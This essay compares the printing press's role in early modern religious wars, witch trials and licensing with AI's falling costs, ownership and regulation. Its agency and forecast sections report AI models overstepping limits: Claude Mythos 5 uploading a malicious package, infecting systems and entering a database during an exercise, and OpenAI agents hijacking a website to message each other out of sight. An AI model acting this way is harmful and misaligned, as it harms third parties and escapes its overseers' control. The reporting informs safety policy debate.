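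Cities were also more likely to begin witch trials when places nearby had recently held them. The odds were almost thirteen times as high for a city whose trading partners were one standard deviation better connected than average. Magistrates seem to have needed the example of other magistrates, as well as a book, before doing something so costly and irregular.

The result for printing is weaker than it looks. Living near a city that printed the manual made no difference. The count of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so the sociologists were comparing periods when printers issued the manual often with periods when they did not. Anything else that changed between those periods could have produced the same pattern.

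Printers issued fourteen editions of the book by 1520, then apparently none until 1574, then fifteen more by 1620, when witch-hunting was near its height. The printers may have been responding to the trials. The sociologists reply that only five of the nine cities where the book was printed held trials. That is evidence against purely local demand, but printers in a centre like Venice sold across Europe, so they could have been responding to trials elsewhere.

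The delay also makes it harder to attribute the witch hunts to printing. Some of the worst hunts, at Würzburg and Bamberg, came in the late 1620s, about 140 years after Kramer's first edition. The sociologists accept that religious strife, hunger and weak government may all have contributed, and they present printing as an additional cause. Their data did not support the idea that bad weather set off trials, at least in cities.

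Harari takes the *Malleus* as a warning about an unregulated market in information, but a licensing board of the time might well have approved the book. Kramer printed it with a papal bull and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne, and courts carried out the hunts. Printers also published the critics, including the Jesuit Friedrich Spee, whose attack on torture appeared in 1631. The hunts declined largely because senior judges grew stricter about evidence. The high court in Paris, for example, began reviewing death sentences for witchcraft and overturned most of them.

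### The English Civil War

Hammond's main example depends on when press controls collapsed, which he dates to 1643 in his first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. They had already collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that punished illegal printing. In June 1643 Parliament restored licensing, and John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* in protest.

In England, the surge in printing began before the civil war. English printers issued about 850 titles in 1640, 2,000 in 1641 and 4,000 in 1642, though the amount of printed paper grew much less because many of these titles were short pamphlets that replaced longer books. Weekly printed reports of Parliament's business began in November 1641, a quarter of a century before the *Oxford Gazette*, which Hammond treats as the birth of English journalism. The King raised his standard at Nottingham, starting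 the war, in August 1642.

The English press was freed after the political crisis had begun. The Scots rebelled against Charles I in 1638, after he tried to impose a new prayer book on them, and in 1640 they defeated his army and occupied Newcastle. Charles needed money to deal with them and had to call a Parliament, which then began dismantling the institutions of royal power. Its members abolished Star Chamber because Charles had used it against his critics, and the freedom of the printers was mostly a side effect. What the printers then published intensified the crisis.

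The clearest case of print worsening an existing conflict came from Ireland, where Catholics rose in October 1641 and killed several thousand Protestants. London pamphlets inflated the number, some to 200,000, which was more than the island's whole Protestant population. King and Parliament agreed on the need to send an army but not on who should command it, because each feared that the other would use it at home. Printed atrocity stories made that dispute more urgent and compromise more dangerous, but the distrust behind it already went back to the 1620s.

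Parliament let press licensing lapse for good in 1695, when England was calmer. This led to many newspapers and bitter party politics, but no civil war. The collapse of controls in 1641 probably mattered because two rival authorities were already competing for control of an army.

### The Thirty Years' War

The Thirty Years' War was the bloodiest of these wars and is the hardest to attribute to printing. It killed perhaps five million people in the Holy Roman Empire, as much as a fifth of the population. It began in 1618, sixty-three years after the Peace of Augsburg. Those years were among the most peaceful in German history, though printers were busy throughout. This weakens the argument that pamphlets caused the war by dividing Germany into hostile religions that eventually fought each other.

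The historian Peter Wilson argues in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009) that the war was mainly a struggle over the constitution of the Empire. The Peace of Augsburg had left out the Calvinists and was vague about who owned Church lands that Protestants had taken. The courts and assemblies that should have settled such disputes gradually stopped working. In 1618 Protestant nobles in Bohemia, who thought their Habsburg ruler was breaking his promises, threw two of his governors out of a window in Prague. The rebels then offered the crown to a Calvinist prince, and the local revolt became a contest over the Emperor's authority.

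The alliances fit Wilson's account. Lutheran Saxony helped the Catholic Emperor put down the Bohemians, and Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Emperor. Wilson thinks the militants who wanted a holy war were a minority, but he does not say religion was a pretext. Other historians give the militants more weight.

Printers made use of the war. After imperial troops sacked Magdeburg in 1631 and some 20,000 people died, about two hundred pamphlets described the event. But the armies had already been fighting for thirteen years, so these pamphlets could not have started the war. A better argument for the influence of print would rely on Eisenstein's point that printed condemnations kept old quarrels alive for new readers. That could have made the Empire's legal disputes harder to settle, but such a slow, diffuse effect is very hard to test.

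### Did Westphalia create the modern state?

In Hammond's second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, the print analogy ends with a new order, as decades of war give way to the Peace of Westphalia and "the mutual recognition of sovereign borders". Historians of the treaties have largely abandoned this account, which was long the standard one in the study of international relations.

The political scientist Andreas Osiander argued against it in a 2001 article on what he called the Westphalian myth. The treaties confirmed that German princes could make alliances, which they were already doing, and forbade them to use those alliances against the Emperor or the Empire. The treaties did not proclaim a principle of sovereignty, and the princes remained members of the Empire, with its courts and its assembly, until 1806. Osiander thinks later scholars wrongly traced the sovereign state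 to 1648, partly because they took anti-Habsburg propaganda from the war at face value. Derek Croxton had reached a related conclusion in 1999. He found that the negotiators did not intend to build a system of equal sovereign states, although their actions may have helped one develop later.

On religion, the treaties took back much of the power that the Peace of Augsburg had given to princes. In most of the Empire, each Church kept the property and rights of worship it had held on 1 January 1624, even if the ruler converted. Calvinists gained legal recognition. When a religious question came before the imperial assembly, Catholics and Protestants discussed it separately and had to agree, so the majority could no longer outvote the minority. The treaties also required rulers to stop people from attacking the settlement in sermons or in writing.

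Exhaustion helped persuade the parties to negotiate, which they did for about five years. But the peace held inside the Empire because lawyers had removed many of the reasons to fight. Germany after the war looked like the old Empire with better rules, not a new system of nation-states. This weakens the prediction that the order following an upheaval in communication will look nothing like the one before it.

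### Other places, with and without presses

Printing is not necessary for religious war if even one such war happened without it, and it is not sufficient if even one society had many presses and no such war. These comparisons cannot be used to estimate how much printing raised the risk, because the places differed in so many other ways.

Bohemia had a religious war before Europe had the printing press. The followers of Jan Hus took over much of the country and from 1420 fought off a series of crusades. They spread their ideas through sermons, songs and handwritten texts in Czech. The fighting ended much as it later did in Germany, with a negotiated settlement. Moderate Hussites defeated the radicals in 1434, then reached an agreement with the Church that let lay people drink the wine at communion. Defenders of the print analogy can fairly answer that the Hussite movement stayed mostly within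 Bohemia, whereas Luther's spread across the Empire in a few years.

A capable government that kept its clergy's obedience could survive a great deal of hostile print, as Venice did. The city had more printers than almost any other in Europe. Some issued Protestant books, which small groups of Venetians read, but from the 1540s the government worked with the Inquisition to suppress these groups. In 1606 the Pope banned church services throughout the republic in a quarrel over Venice's power to try priests. Both sides argued their case in pamphlets, and French diplomats settled the dispute the following year without a war.

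The Chinese were printing Buddhist texts from woodblocks by the ninth century, and Koreans were casting metal type before Gutenberg was born. But neither country had a single Church that claimed authority over everyone's salvation, so a reformer like Luther would have had nothing quite like Rome to break with. Korean governments also controlled much of the metal type and printed small editions for officials.

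China also had a religious war linked to print. In the 1830s a missionary's helper in Canton handed a printed Christian tract to Hong Xiuquan, a failed examination candidate. Hong later decided that he was the younger brother of Jesus, and the Taiping war he led from 1850 killed at least twenty million people. China was already weakened by famine, debt and foreign defeat, so it is again hard to say how much the tract contributed.

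The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a society that kept printing out. Jewish refugees were printing in Istanbul by 1493, but Muslims there printed almost nothing in Arabic script until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened his press in the 1720s. The historian Kathryn Schwartz reported in 2017 that no one has produced the decrees with which, according to many books, sultans banned such printing in 1485 and 1515, and that the story rests largely on European writers. Rubin and two co-authors had earlier accepted the bans, arguing that sultans did not want to undermine the religious scholars they relied on for legitimacy. Without the decrees, weak demand is at least as plausible an explanation, since the empire had plenty of scribes and readers who liked their work.

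Religious violence also broke out where there were no presses. In 1511, followers of the Safavid shah, a rival ruler whom many of them revered as holy, rebelled in Ottoman Anatolia and killed the grand vizier who came to suppress them.

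## How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

People who sell AI often say that printing "democratized knowledge" and that AI will do something equally good. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) similarly says that cheap printing "democratized and stimulated human inquiry". In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the book historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) objects that the slogan is wrong even about printing. If "printing" means stamping text onto a surface, the cylinder seals of ancient Mesopotamia did that thousands of years earlier. If it means Gutenberg's machine, that achieved nothing without paper, roads and customers who could already read. She adds that democratization means giving more people political representation, whereas printing gave more people the chance to buy things, a lot of which she calls "bullshit".

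The best reply to Drimmer's objection is to drop the slogan and rely on the measurements. Dittmar and Seabold's article for the LSE shows that books became steadily cheaper, and that printers went from publishing almost entirely in Latin to publishing both popular and scholarly books in local languages. More people could therefore get texts they could read, whatever the quality of those texts. The objection does little to weaken the arguments of Hammond or Harari, who never supposed that print was good for democracy. It does count against the optimists, because people can have access to a technology without any control over it. Someone with a cheap subscription can use an AI model but has no say in how the company runs it.

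### Speed

Dittmar and Seabold put the fall in book prices at 2.4 per cent a year. At that rate, books lost about 91 per cent of their price over a century (0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09).

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten every year. At that rate, the same 91 per cent drop takes between 13 and 18 months. They collected old price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what each model cost to run through tests of science, mathematics and programming. Costing the whole test matters because companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and newer models use many more tokens to reason through a problem.

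Rates of decline vary widely around the average. On the science test, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also gives a range of five- to tenfold but warns that tests may overstate the abilities of the cheap models. Developers train many of these models to imitate larger ones, and they tend to be more brittle in other uses.

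According to Gundlach and colleagues, the best models have meanwhile become three to eighteen times more expensive to run each year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar split in the price per token. The price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show no clear trend. Book prices took about 28 years to halve. So the comparison with books works for abilities AI already has, and much less well for its newest ones.

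Hammond expects the whole transition to be compressed, and these figures support him on its first stage. The price of books fell by between two-thirds and four-fifths between Gutenberg's Bible and Luther's theses, and AI prices can fall that much in a year or less. Adoption can be quick too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25 per cent did by August, though some authors may have become more willing to admit it. But the Thirty Years' War began a century after Luther's theses, when print had long been cheap. We can infer little from cheaper AI about how long courts, parties and armies will take to reach a crisis.

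### Ownership

By 1500, printers had worked in more than two hundred European towns. Anyone who knew the craft could build a press and run it without further help from Mainz, where Gutenberg had set up his. The strongest AI models, by contrast, belong to a few companies, because hardly anyone else can afford to make them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

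Yet the companies don't keep their lead for long. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, as measured by Epoch AI's index of general ability. They are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October, and the British government's AI testers found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

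Concentrated ownership might favour the first of Hammond's two bad endings, the surveillance state that he, Bullock and their colleagues call the "despotic Leviathan", because a government can put pressure on a handful of companies more easily than on thousands of printers. Open weights might favour the second, a collapse they call the "absent Leviathan", because no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

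That matching is too simple, because a surveillance state with cameras, files and police doesn't need the best model. An open-weight model may be good enough to search the footage, so open weights can strengthen a despot too. They threaten a state mainly where attackers lacked only skill. For example, Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

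So far there is little sign of collapse. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Two polls three months apart would miss a slow change, and they don't cover attacks on companies or governments. Still, the evidence in late 2026 is somewhat more consistent with a state that can make companies obey than with one that is losing control.

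### Agency

Harari thinks the comparison breaks down because AI can compose new texts and make its own decisions, such as whether a bank should lend to someone. A press could copy the Bible or *The Hammer of Witches*, but it couldn't write either book or choose which one to print.

Two social scientists, a psychologist and a statistician reject this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). They argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what others have written, and so belongs with print, libraries and markets. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model condenses a vast body of text into patterns it can recombine. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. An intelligent agent, by contrast,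 acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world and forms new goals. The researchers allow that some future system might do this, but they don't think that making today's models larger will produce one. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

Events in 2026 make that position harder to defend. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was asked to find hidden text on a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected to the internet.

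Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email provider, registered with the main public repository for Python software and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described this as a simulation. Anthropic then reran the episode with stronger hints that the target was real, and the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous.

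A library catalogue does not behave like this, but Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything, and each run involved a single model working alone. The models chose their own means to an end that people had set. That is enough to support Harari's practical point, since a machine can do harm its owner never asked for without having goals of its own, but it does not refute Farrell and colleagues on new goals. Incidents at OpenAI involved groups of models. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that a swarm of the company's agents broke into a German website and used it to leave messages for each other.

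Farrell and colleagues may still be right about how AI will affect most people, who mainly read what it writes. They expect old quarrels over print to return, including those over whether the technology makes culture more uniform and how much distributors should pay the people whose work they use. They also point out that editors, peer review and libel law appeared because people worked to create them. Harari makes a similar argument about the scientific academies.

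But the history of print has no case of people losing control to the technology itself. When the Church lost control of printers and Luther lost control of his readers, other people gained it. The two centuries after Gutenberg therefore provide no evidence about how likely people are to lose control to AI, and Cowen's argument from uncertainty can't supply that evidence either.

### Licensing

Authorities soon tried to control print by licensing. In 1515, Pope Leo X required Church approval for all books. In England, a royal charter of 1557 gave the Stationers' Company, the book trade's guild, a near-monopoly of printing and the right to search for illegal presses, so the printers who profited from the rules also enforced them. A decree of 1586 restricted presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge.

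Rome issued its first general Index of Prohibited Books in 1559. Catholics could not print, own or read the listed works without permission, but Rome could not enforce the ban on printers in Protestant cities. In 1627 Thomas James, the first librarian of Oxford's Bodleian Library, published a catalogue of banned books as a guide to what the library should buy.

English licensing returned after its collapse in the 1640s and ended in 1695, when Parliament let the law expire. The Commons complained mainly about practical matters such as the Stationers' monopoly and intrusive searches, and said little about freedom of expression. People no longer needed permission to publish, but the government could still prosecute them for what they had published.

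Licensing could do harm even where it worked. The economists Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix studied scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. When Church censorship began, censored authors were better scholars than uncensored ones, judged by their publications, but the gap narrowed over time. The economists used this pattern to fit a model of how scholars choose their subjects, and estimated in a 2023 article that censorship lowered the average scholar's output by about 30 per cent on a logarithmic scale. They attributed half of the loss to books becoming unavailable and half to talented people moving into safer fields. The estimate depends on the model being right about why people moved, but if it is, a count of banned books would miss half of the damage.

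American lawmakers are now choosing between similar kinds of control for AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Amendments in July 2025 expanded the bill into a transparency requirement for the largest companies, according to Senator Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider shift towards published safety plans, after an earlier period when OpenAI itself called for licences. In 1643 the Stationers likewise petitioned Parliament to restore licensing. An established company can want strict rules because it fears the technology, its competitors, or both.

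In 2026 the federal government moved back towards approving AI models before release, though no law required it. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 model a limited release at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, and launched it broadly after the administration agreed in July. A bipartisan letter published by Representative Liccardo's office questioned the legal basis for federal restrictions on two Claude models. The review scheme is officially voluntary, but five Democratic senators complain that its standards are opaque in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office.

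*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each give federal control a legal basis and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main method of control |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models inside companies, and models must meet federal safety standards |
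| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations evaluate models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, or what goes into developing them. The nearest precedent in print is the Crown's limit on presses. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which resembles the English approach after 1695. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At current rates, the price of a given AI ability would fall by more than 90% in that time.

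An examiner can know less about a model than a censor could know about a text. A censor could read a whole book, and the copies on sale would contain much the same text. Examiners cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so they have to test it, and it will meet situations they never thought of. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5 could behave. Approving a model therefore relies on an uncertain prediction of its behaviour. An open-weight model can also change after approval, because users can retrain it or remove its safeguards.

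The other difference makes licensing easier to defend for AI. Book licensing existed to suppress opinions. A rule against releasing a model that can break into computers need not suppress any, although a government could also use the power to block models whose answers it dislikes. Enforcement should be easier too, since a huge data centre is harder to hide than a press. The Index failed because banned books came in from abroad, and AI licensing would fail the same way if a foreign company published a similar model a few months later.

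### Hammond's forecasts so far

Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation gives dated forecasts, so readers can check some of them. The first forecast period runs from 2024 to 2027 and has about a year left.

| Forecast for 2024–27 | State of things in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most content on the internet becomes synthetic | Not established |
| News media and Hollywood are the first to fight AI | Largely right, though Hollywood's writers were already on strike when he wrote |
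| Several AI agents leak onto the internet and infect computers | Partly right, on a small scale |
| Countries rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications | Wrong so far; private companies still own the leading systems |
| Science begins to accelerate | Right at least in mathematics, where 6 per cent of August's preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution |

The forecast about synthetic content is hard to check because nobody can measure the whole internet. Graphite, a marketing company, estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new online articles and that the share had levelled off. Images are even harder to count because, according to Epoch AI, American adults can identify those made by recent AI models only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

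Hammond's forecast about escaping agents was good for 2023. He compared them to the Morris worm, a program that spread across much of the early internet in 1988. Claude Mythos 5's package got onto other people's computers, but it reached only fifteen systems and didn't spread from one to the next.

Hammond's forecasts for 2028–31 can't be proved wrong yet, but some are already coming true. He expected Washington to have taken steps to regulate the leading AI companies by then, and it has begun to do so. He also expected the gap between open and closed models to widen. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which fits his forecast but is too small a change to mean much. He forecast overwhelmed regulators and courts for 2032–35, and the break-up of the United States into small jurisdictions for after 2040.

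The most important forecast for 2028–31 is that the largest models will prove "eminently controllable", because alignment, the problem of making a model do what people intend, gets easier as models grow. The evidence from 2026 is mostly against it. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training produced the improvement, and a model with a 30 per cent rate is still far from eminently controllable. Irwin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is both more capable than its predecessors and harder to monitor.

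There may also be less time than Hammond allowed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as next summer. Hammond's story puts the decisive danger near 2045, when engineers switch on a superintelligence after the institutions that might have stopped them have decayed. This order, with institutional decay first and superintelligence second, depends on models being controllable. If they are hard to control now, governments face both problems at once, though with their institutions still largely intact.
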